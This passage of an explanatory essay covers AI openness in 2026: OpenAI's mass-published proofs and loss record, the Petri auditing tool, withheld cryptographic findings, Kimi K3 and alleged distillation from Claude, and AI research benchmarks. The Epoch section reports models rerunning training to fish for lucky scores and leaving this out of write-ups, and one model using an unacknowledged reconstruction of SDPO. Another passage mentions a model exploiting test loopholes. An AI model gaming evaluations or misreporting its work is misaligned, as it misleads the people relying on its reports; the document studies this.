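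Some people also worry that companies drive volunteers away from open-source projects. Haese and Peukert, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, looked for this effect in 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub. In both volunteer-led and company-led projects, they compared contributions before and after a new company joined.

Contributions from outsiders rose in both kinds of project and stayed higher over the following year, and those from the projects' owners rose as well. Haese and Peukert describe a similar pattern in Chromium, Google's open-source browser code. When Microsoft adopted Chromium for Edge, many new contributors arrived, and people reported and fixed more vulnerabilities.

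These results are evidence against the idea that companies usually crowd volunteers out, but they don't show that the companies caused the increase. A company may choose a project because it is already becoming popular, in which case contributions might have risen anyway. The article also doesn't give the size of the increase. A count of contributions can't show who makes the decisions, because a project could gain hundreds of volunteers while one company still controlled its direction.

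In 2021, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch changed the software's licence, and part of the community left to develop a separate version. Haese and Peukert want regulators to ask who maintains a project and how it settles disputes, as well as whether its code is public. The Agentic AI Foundation makes a sudden change of licence or ownership less likely, because the original company no longer holds the project alone. The foundation offers less protection against eight large companies that agree with each other.

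### Changing the model

The main reply to the lock-in charge is that open protocols also make it easier to leave a vendor. A company that has built 50 MCP servers around Claude can keep all of them, along with its AGENTS.md files, if it switches to another model.

Each company's API has its own format, so software written for one often needs extensive changes to work with another. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that developers can move their code between APIs that follow the Open Responses template without major changes. OpenAI based the template on its own API. This makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to leave, but it also makes it easier for competitors' customers to move to OpenAI, and developers learn a format that OpenAI designed. Switching can still take work, because instructions that work well with one model may need rewriting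 for the next.

These protocols also work with open-weight models. A post on the Agentic AI Foundation blog describes running goose entirely offline on a desktop Nvidia computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the larger gpt-oss model. Meta has tested Muse Spark Open on the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas. An organisation that runs such a model itself could therefore use the same connectors as ChatGPT.

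So far, few organisations seem to do this. According to another post on the foundation's blog, almost all current use of MCP is in the cloud, on large models with plenty of computing power. Each tool's description takes up some of the text a model can handle at once, and small local models have less room for long lists of tools. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, reduced this problem by showing its model three tools at first instead of 100, and letting it look up the others when needed.

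## OpenAI's published proofs and training record

Anyone who can follow a published proof can use it without a model, whereas MCP and AGENTS.md do little without one. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In November, it released a record of how well its models had learned to predict text since GPT-3.5. From these releases, outsiders learned much about what OpenAI's models could do but very little about how the company had trained them.

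### Hundreds of results in one day

OpenAI had published a smaller set in August, when an early version of its Astra model solved ten open problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

On 28 August, OpenAI began training a new internal model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, within a month the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about how fluids move, along with more than 100 other long-standing problems. The main release came on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model.

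The table combines their count with the description in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| | Published on 6 October | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 722 papers on 372 problems | |
| Prompts and reasoning | Prompts and short summaries of the reasoning for 10 results | Prompts for the rest, and the full reasoning for all of them |
| Attempts | The number of problems tried | The failed attempts themselves |
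| Computing | The average used per result | |
| The model | | The weights, training data and training method |

The model produced at least a partial result for 372 problems, or 9% of those it tried. OpenAI describes 63% of these as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of all those attempted. Mathematicians need the number of failures to judge how good the model is, so publishing it was a real improvement on August.

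Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

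Some errors were found within days. By 8 October, OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Of 719 manuscripts, 300 (42%) had a version of their main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

### What a reader can do with the Unique Games proof

One of the 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. Every rule links two variables, and the value of the first determines the value of the second. If some solution obeys every rule, a computer can find it easily by trying each value for one variable and working out the rest.

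Khot conjectured that the puzzles become extremely hard when no perfect solution exists. Suppose that 99% of the rules can hold at once in some puzzles, and no more than 1% can in others. If Khot is right, even telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard when there are enough possible values. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

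The result also limits how well computers can approximate solutions to other problems. Max Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, so a better fast method almost certainly doesn't exist.

A reader can download the proof and check it in Lean. The Lean version states the theorem and every step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. The reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI or understand the argument, but someone has to read the formal statement and make sure it expresses the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about a later OpenAI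 proof. Sometimes this is quick. The formal statement of another October result, about the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and an outsider soon repeated the check.

Understanding the Unique Games proof is much harder. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson. Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also found that its citations were often irrelevant and that it relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply. Its central construction was a completely new kind of code, unlike the ones specialists had tried. Moshkovitz asked Astra what the paper claimed about one component, and Astra answered by combining statements from all over the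 text.

Readers can use the theorem in their own work, rewrite the proof, or look for a simpler one. Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof exists. But readers can't ask the model that wrote the paper why it chose that code, look through its full record for ideas it tried and abandoned, or give it their own problem. On 6 October, OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date.

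Some mathematicians can use other OpenAI models for free. OpenAI offered this access to 100,000 researchers at selected institutions in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, and raised the number to 200,000 on 16 November. Like the subscriptions for open-source maintainers, this is access to a tool. It can help researchers read the papers, but those at institutions outside the programme have to pay or do without.

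### How mathematicians reacted

The release gave mathematicians a huge amount to read. In May, when one of OpenAI's models disproved a single conjecture in discrete geometry, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper to explain it. Nobody could have done this for 372 problems at once. Some of the papers also depend on each other. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release.

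Before publishing, OpenAI consulted an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study whose members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The Association for Human Mathematics still condemned the release, complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson considers that position untenable because anyone may try to solve an open problem, and because avoiding AI would more clearly protect mathematicians' careers than serve the public. But he also wants researchers to press AI companies to behave better.

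Researchers' careers are still a serious concern. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes "a complicated mix of feelings" about the August proofs. One of the proofs settled a question that Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

The much larger October release also unsettled mathematicians. More than three dozen described it in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", according to Signal Desk's summary of a report in The Verge.

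OpenAI changed its approach for three more results on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study each result. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese report based on interviews by The Verge, the experts' advice led to three kinds of release.

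- In mathematics, OpenAI published a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and left researchers to organise themselves. The conjecture concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in all directions.
- In computer science, it published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and planned an outside group to interpret it. The hypothesis held that no method for certain problems is much faster than trying every possibility.
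- In physics, it withheld a result about the strong nuclear force and left an outside group to decide how to release it.

Some researchers, annoyed again, wanted the whole field to help with the checking and asked why OpenAI should choose the experts who would control it. This complaint is strongest for the physics result, because nobody outside the chosen group could examine it. OpenAI's choice of experts matters much less in mathematics, since anyone can download the proof and form their own group to check it.

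### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's November release is about pretraining, the stage of training that produces a base model. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero. The pretraining loss, which OpenAI also calls log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens.

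Developers measure this on text kept out of the training data, because a model could memorise text it had trained on. OpenAI used a fixed set of code from its own projects. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of the figures. The right-hand column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI averaged natural logarithms per token.

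| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These differences look small, but predicting the next token well can take a lot of understanding. To predict the next line of a program, a model may have to work out what the program is for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other AI techniques draw on the intelligence that this simple prediction process creates. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by loss and to base shared safety standards on that measure.

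### What METR could and couldn't calculate

OpenAI's record covers 13 models, which is enough to estimate a trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 in about five to six months.

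That forecast assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue. Progress before 2026 was also less steady than the average of 0.022 a year suggests. The improvement of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 equals more than three and a half years of progress at that rate. Even so, the recent acceleration is large, and outsiders could not have measured it without OpenAI's figures.

The record doesn't show why progress accelerated, because more chips, a larger model, better text or a better training method could all produce the same loss. Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop in loss of the same size requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor, so steady growth in computing should bring slower progress. OpenAI may therefore have found better methods or increased its computing very sharply. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes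 a reaction from someone at METR, who thinks that much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. To test this, outsiders would need to know how much computing and data went into each model.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the test code and most of the models are private. Other labs would need a common set of text to compare their models with OpenAI's. A model's ability to predict OpenAI's code may also not carry over equally to other kinds of text.

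The record still has value, partly because labs seldom publish such figures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls it "great and rare transparency". Some observers had suspected that pretraining was running out of improvements, and the record was direct evidence against that. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

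### From the transformer to the GPT-4 report

Labs used to publish much more about their methods. In 2017, eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all of today's leading language models use. The paper gave enough detail for others to build a transformer, and Google also released code. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later.

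OpenAI was still fairly open in 2020, when its paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion weights, and the mixture of text used to train it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying generative AI papers it considered strategically important by six months. A researcher there told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today.

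The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their leading models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed some of its questions and companies between those years, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing power.

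The labs still publish research, but they have become much more selective about it. Between 23 September and 26 October 2026, OpenAI posted at least four items that it labels as research publications, including a mental-health benchmark and the two sets of results described above. A lab can release a proof or a benchmark without helping a rival train a better model, but a detailed account of its training would help.

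### Petri and other safety tools

Safety testing is one field in which closed labs still publish working methods. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing how AI models behave. A researcher uses ordinary language to describe a situation, such as an employee discovering that their company is committing fraud. An auditor model plays the user and imitates any software the tested model tries to use. Another model then scores the conversation for problems such as deception or flattery. Anthropic first used Petri to test 14 models from several companies in 111 situations.

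Anyone can read Petri's code, change its situations and scoring rules, and use it on a rival's model through an API. They can therefore repeat Anthropic's test or argue that it measures the wrong thing, which nobody can do with OpenAI's loss figures. They still have to pay for the models the tool calls. Because the tests are public, a developer could also train a model to behave well in those situations without making it safer elsewhere. Researchers can partly avoid this by writing new situations and keeping them private.

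Anthropic gives up little by publishing Petri. The tool helps other developers find bad behaviour in their models, but probably does much less to help them build more capable ones. Anthropic also benefits if competitors' models are safer, because a serious accident at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them.

### The cryptographic findings

Closed labs have been more cautious about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, passwords and private messages. In late July 2026, Anthropic announced weaknesses it had found with Mythos Preview after spending $100,000 on tokens, according to Willison. By December, the labs had found weaknesses they were unwilling to publish.

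In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to these findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also said they had informed the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit later work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

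Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she reasons that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. If another group finds the same weakness and keeps it secret, people will go on relying on protection that no longer works.

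### The case for publishing methods

One reason to publish a method is to let others check the finding, but some findings can be checked without it. A computer can check the Unique Games proof without anyone knowing how OpenAI trained its model. Those training details would matter much more for the loss record. With enough information about the models and the test data, outsiders could find out whether 0.76 was accurate and why the figure had fallen.

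The restricted cryptographic findings are even harder for outsiders to judge. The public has to trust the labs' and the government's assurance that there is no immediate threat. The labs could show the details to independent cryptographers without publishing them, much as Project Glasswing sends private reports to maintainers, but someone would have to choose the cryptographers.

Publishing a method also lets more people try to improve it, and the transformer is the best example. After Google published the design, researchers at many other organisations adapted it to images, speech and protein structures. OpenAI's October papers could have a similar effect within mathematics. Four other papers in the release already cite the zeta-function result, and outside researchers wrote at least one follow-up within days. But readers will learn about number theory or complexity from the papers, not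 how to build a model that can prove such theorems.

### The case for holding some back

The argument about misuse is convincing for cryptography. A maintainer can fix a bug in a file-transfer tool with one update, and even that often takes months. Replacing a weak encryption method can take years, because thousands of products use it and some devices never receive updates. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they know how to break the encryption. A delay gives people time to change systems if the labs warn the right people.

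Very little of this applies to the other releases. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use, harmful or otherwise, for any of the October results, and a list of loss figures can't help anyone attack a computer. The model behind the proofs could be more dangerous, because the ability that lets it solve open problems could also let it find weaknesses in encryption. In September, OpenAI wrote that discoveries in mathematics can have many applications and that it was still working out how to offer these abilities more widely. That is a reasonable argument for caution about the model, but not for keeping a proof secret.

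Companies also hold methods back to stay ahead of competitors. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which became one of Google's most serious competitors. A company that expects the same outcome may invest less in research or keep the results to itself. For the public, Google's loss matters only if it reduces later research. There is little sign of that so far, because Google and its rivals have spent far more on AI since ChatGPT appeared.

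Secrecy may also protect an advantage for only a short time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training in detail. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model and an account of its training. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which calculations need an enormous number of additions and multiplications. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two companies proved different lower bounds, which suggests that neither simply copied the other.

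A lead of a few months can still be worth a great deal to a company that sells access to the best model, though AI tools may shorten that lead further if they help outsiders rediscover unpublished methods. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how it trained its model, so outsiders don't know whether the two companies used similar methods for VP ≠ VNP.

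## Kimi K3 and the use of closed models to build open ones

Anthropic and OpenAI keep most of their training methods private, but they sell access to the resulting models. Other developers could train their own models on a closed model's answers, or ask it to invent training methods as good as the unpublished ones. If either approach worked well enough, they would have less need for the closed model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot has been accused of training on Claude's answers, and its Kimi K3, which is free to download, came closer to the best closed models than almost anyone expected.

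### What Moonshot released

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 through its own apps and API, then published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot also published a detailed technical report and three pieces of training software (MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv). This gave other developers more help with training their own models than OpenAI's supporting code for gpt-oss, which was mostly for running the model.

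The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about 4.5 bits per weight. Just holding the model in memory takes at least 20 H100 chips, or about $500,000 of hardware at early-2025 prices. Few people can run K3 themselves, but on the day Moonshot released the weights, seven companies were selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

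Moonshot has tightened its licence since the previous generation. Kimi K2, from July 2025, used the MIT licence with an added requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence is no longer labelled a modified MIT licence, although Lv calls it one. The new licence requires companies that sell access to models to get a separate agreement if they and their affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. A large cloud company would therefore need one even if it earned almost nothing from K3. Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

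Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Tiny Core Studios' *Kimi K3 promises a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight release* (2026). The gap was small on popular benchmarks. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts K3 within three points of Fable 5, at a much lower cost per task. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* calls the cost only slightly lower. It also reports that K3 lagged in mathematics and that an independent British test found it far behind the leading closed models at cyberattacks. Artzi, writing the day after the release, thought it would take a few weeks to see how much of the gap had really closed, because public benchmarks had become "a very poor measure of model capability".

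### How distillation works

In distillation, people usually call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from its answers the student.

1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems, exam questions or long tasks for an agent.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, along with any reasoning and use of tools that the teacher's owner lets customers see.
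3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as in pretraining, except that the text now comes from the teacher.

Developers can train a student model more effectively if they have the teacher model's weights than if they can only use it through an API, because each answer gives them much more information. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 30%. The recorded answer contains only the word the teacher picked. A developer with the weights can also see the probability of every token and train the student to match them all. K3's weights can be used this way, so Moonshot's competitors can get more training information from each of K3's answers than Anthropic's customers can get from each of Claude's.

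Distillation can work very well for skills that the prompts cover. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples that it had prepared with its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, it scored only 47% and the training took more compute.

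Distillation works less well for skills that the prompts don't cover. The student learns from the teacher's answers but not from the years of experiments and data selection behind them. When a question is unfamiliar, it may imitate the style of an expert answer without being able to work out the answer. It also learns the teacher's mistakes, unless the developer catches them. Distillation can help a developer catch up, but one who only copies will find it hard to overtake the teacher.

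The Decoder suggests that K3's weaknesses in cyberattacks and mathematics could be signs of distillation. The mathematics part is doubtful, because distillation improved DeepSeek's student models at mathematics more than almost any other method would have. A model can also score low on hacking because its developer deliberately left hacking material out of the training data, as Moonshot did for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

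### The dispute over Moonshot's training

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of breaking its terms of service. According to the software vendor Miraflow, Anthropic said Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations with Claude and had trained its own models on them. Anthropic made similar accusations against two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The accusation against Moonshot came five months before K3, so it concerns the company's earlier work.

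Millions of conversations are a small amount of text by the standards of pretraining. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and five million conversations averaging 4,000 tokens each would add up to 20 billion, or 0.13% of that total. Claude therefore can't have supplied much of the text from which Moonshot's models learned language and general knowledge. But DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were also tiny next to any pretraining set, and they greatly improved the models trained on them, so a few million good conversations could matter a great deal in the later stages of training.

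The dates make it unlikely that Moonshot got K3 close to Fable 5 by copying Fable 5 itself. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days when Anthropic switched it off on 12 June, and K3 was on sale by 17 July. Even if Fable 5 came back quickly, Moonshot would have had only weeks to collect its answers, train K3 on them and test the result. Moonshot could more easily have used older Claude models, but those were weaker.

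Distillation also can't account for K3's new design. A model's answers don't reveal its architecture, so Moonshot couldn't have copied the design from Claude's. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the model's download page, lists two new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Moonshot claims the new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, though the figure deserves some suspicion because there is no standard unit of intelligence.

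Artzi reports that other people were also divided. Some doubted the recent accusations because of their timing or because they didn't think distillation was effective enough, while others found evidence for them. Nobody outside Moonshot has the records needed to quantify how much Claude's answers contributed to K3. Anthropic can see from its logs which answers Claude gave to suspicious accounts, but not what Moonshot did with them. Outsiders can compare K3's phrasing with Claude's, but K3 could have learned that phrasing from the many Claude-written pages on the public web. The best test would be to train a second K3 without any Claude answers and compare the two, which only Moonshot could do. If K3 had met the Open Source AI Definition, Moonshot would at least have had to describe where its training data came from.

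If Anthropic is right, some of Claude's abilities reached the public through Moonshot's downloadable models, without Anthropic's consent.

### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's terms of use have long barred people from using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using Claude to train competing models without its approval. These rules hardly affect a maintainer who uses Codex to fix a file-transfer tool, but a nonprofit that wants to train an open rival to Claude would have to either train it without the best available model's output or lose its right to use the service.

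A contract like this is hard to enforce against someone who opens accounts under false names in another country. Anthropic can close the accounts it finds, but it can't take back the answers those accounts already received. The contract also doesn't cover people who later download the finished model, since they never agreed to it.

The labs can also build limits into their models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safeguards against competing AI development. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported that two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, refused one of the eight AI research tasks in its test. The refusals may have had nothing to do with competition, although researchers lose the models' help whatever the cause. Some of the tasks involve adversarial prompts, which are attempts to make a model misbehave, and a safeguard could easily mistake such research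 for an attack.

### Epoch's rediscovery test

An outsider who obeys the contract could still use a closed model for AI research that doesn't compete with its owner. The research group Epoch AI ran a test that bears on how much this would make up for the methods that labs keep secret. It asked closed models to match an innovation they had never seen.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. A model learning to program usually receives a single score for each solution, perhaps 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails. A score of 0 doesn't show which of several thousand tokens caused the failure. SDPO uses the error message that a failed program usually produces. It shows the model its attempt again, this time with the message, and the model assigns new probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Training then moves the model's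 original probabilities towards the new ones, so the model in effect distils itself and needs no stronger teacher.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique for the later stages of training. The technique had to beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth perhaps $7,500, and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

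Neither came close to SDPO. Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Epoch credited Fable 5 with 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique failed to improve performance.

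Both models reported better results than this. When their progress slowed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training is partly random, so this makes a useless method look good. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but anyone who relied on either write-up would have been misled.

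Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while the researchers were finishing their work and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper itself, but none of the three models matched the original result.

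The test covered one innovation and a handful of models, and Epoch chose an innovation that had worked. Human researchers also try many ideas that fail, and most of them would not reinvent SDPO in 3,000 GPU-hours either. A fairer reading is that access to Sol or Fable 5 was a poor substitute for this particular publication. SDPO's inventors put their code on GitHub, where anyone can download it in a minute or two, whereas the closed models used thousands of dollars of computing to produce much less.

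### Why TasteVal's results look so different

In the same month, Jaffe and Sherburn published results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. They found that Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

TasteVal divides research between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model under test, decides what experiments to run and draws conclusions from them. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs and reports the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to act as the Researcher under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became that task's standard.

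Each model's score is its compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of GPU time to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, mostly because experts are paid salaries.

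| | Epoch's test | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a training technique | Get the best score on a set problem |
| Human standard | A successful published method | The best of at least two experts |
| GPU time per attempt | 3,000 hours | 40 hours |
| Who wrote the code | The tested model | A separate model |
| Best result without prior knowledge | 15% of the human gain (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (Opus 5.5) |

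The two results in the last row use different units, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models Epoch tested. But the difference in human standards probably matters more. Epoch compared the models with an idea good enough to become a paper, while TasteVal's experts had a single GPU and 120 hours.

TasteVal also doesn't reward invention much. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the submissions by originality. Some tuned a known recipe, others combined published techniques, and a few changed a technique's structure. None contained a structural component new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined published techniques. A model could therefore beat the experts at TasteVal without doing what Epoch asked for.

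A clear score also helps. In TasteVal, the Researcher can check each submission against a quick and reliable test. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by hiding the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is large but not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts in the comparison still had the clear score. Real researchers often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress.

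The separate Coder seems to explain very little. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when the Coder did one of them.

In both tests, the models were careless about random variation. The best human experts in TasteVal first measured how much the score changed between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The models in Epoch's test did repeat their runs, but they did it to pick the ones that scored well by chance.

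Other experiments fit this pattern. The AI company Prime Intellect had several open and closed models try to beat a public record for training speed without internet access. Some were far better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly just shortened the training. Fable 5 beat the record by using a technique from a neighbouring field, though it also exploited loopholes in the test. Importing an idea is well short of inventing one, but a lot of useful human research consists of importing ideas.

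These findings may soon be out of date. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from METR, agree about the speed and add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. The quality of the final results in TasteVal has doubled only about every 15 months. Newer models reach an expert's result sooner, but they don't yet surpass it by a proportionally larger margin.

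### Faster factoring with open-source software

Closed models do better when they start from a good open-source program. In September 2026, two engineers used AI coding agents to break the record for factoring an RSA number. RSA encryption relies on two large primes being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

Factoring 1,649 shows the basic trick on a small scale. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² by it leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. That means 1,649 must divide their difference, which is (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 is 17 × 97.

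The quadratic sieve automates the search for remainders that combine in this way. Record attempts use the number field sieve, a related method that is faster but more complicated. Most of the work is testing huge numbers of candidates independently, which suits graphics chips well.

The record for factoring RSA numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude 16 days later. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. They needed no new theory. After the first record, a commenter on Hacker News had guessed that it came from "a tweak here and there plus faster hardware".

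In *Quadratic sieve*, Lawrence reports a similar experience with OpenAI's Codex on smaller numbers. Codex was "a terrific coder" and could do every step of the calculation, but Lawrence couldn't get it to carry out the whole analysis by itself. It needed help dividing its effort among writing code, gathering data and thinking about the theory.

Anyone can confirm the two records by multiplying the factors, but can't recover the improved program from them. Open-source licences generally let people keep their changes private as long as they only run the software themselves, so the original projects gain only if Lu and Weis share their code. Sharing it may call for caution, because Weis says that many organisations with data-centre graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. Maintainers of ordinary software benefit more from a closed agent, because they normally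 publish the fixes it writes.

### What access can replace

A maintainer fixing a bug can get most of what a closed model's weights would offer just by having access to the model, because the maintainer needs only a working patch. Much the same is true of an engineer who wants to speed up a slow program and has a clear way to measure its speed.

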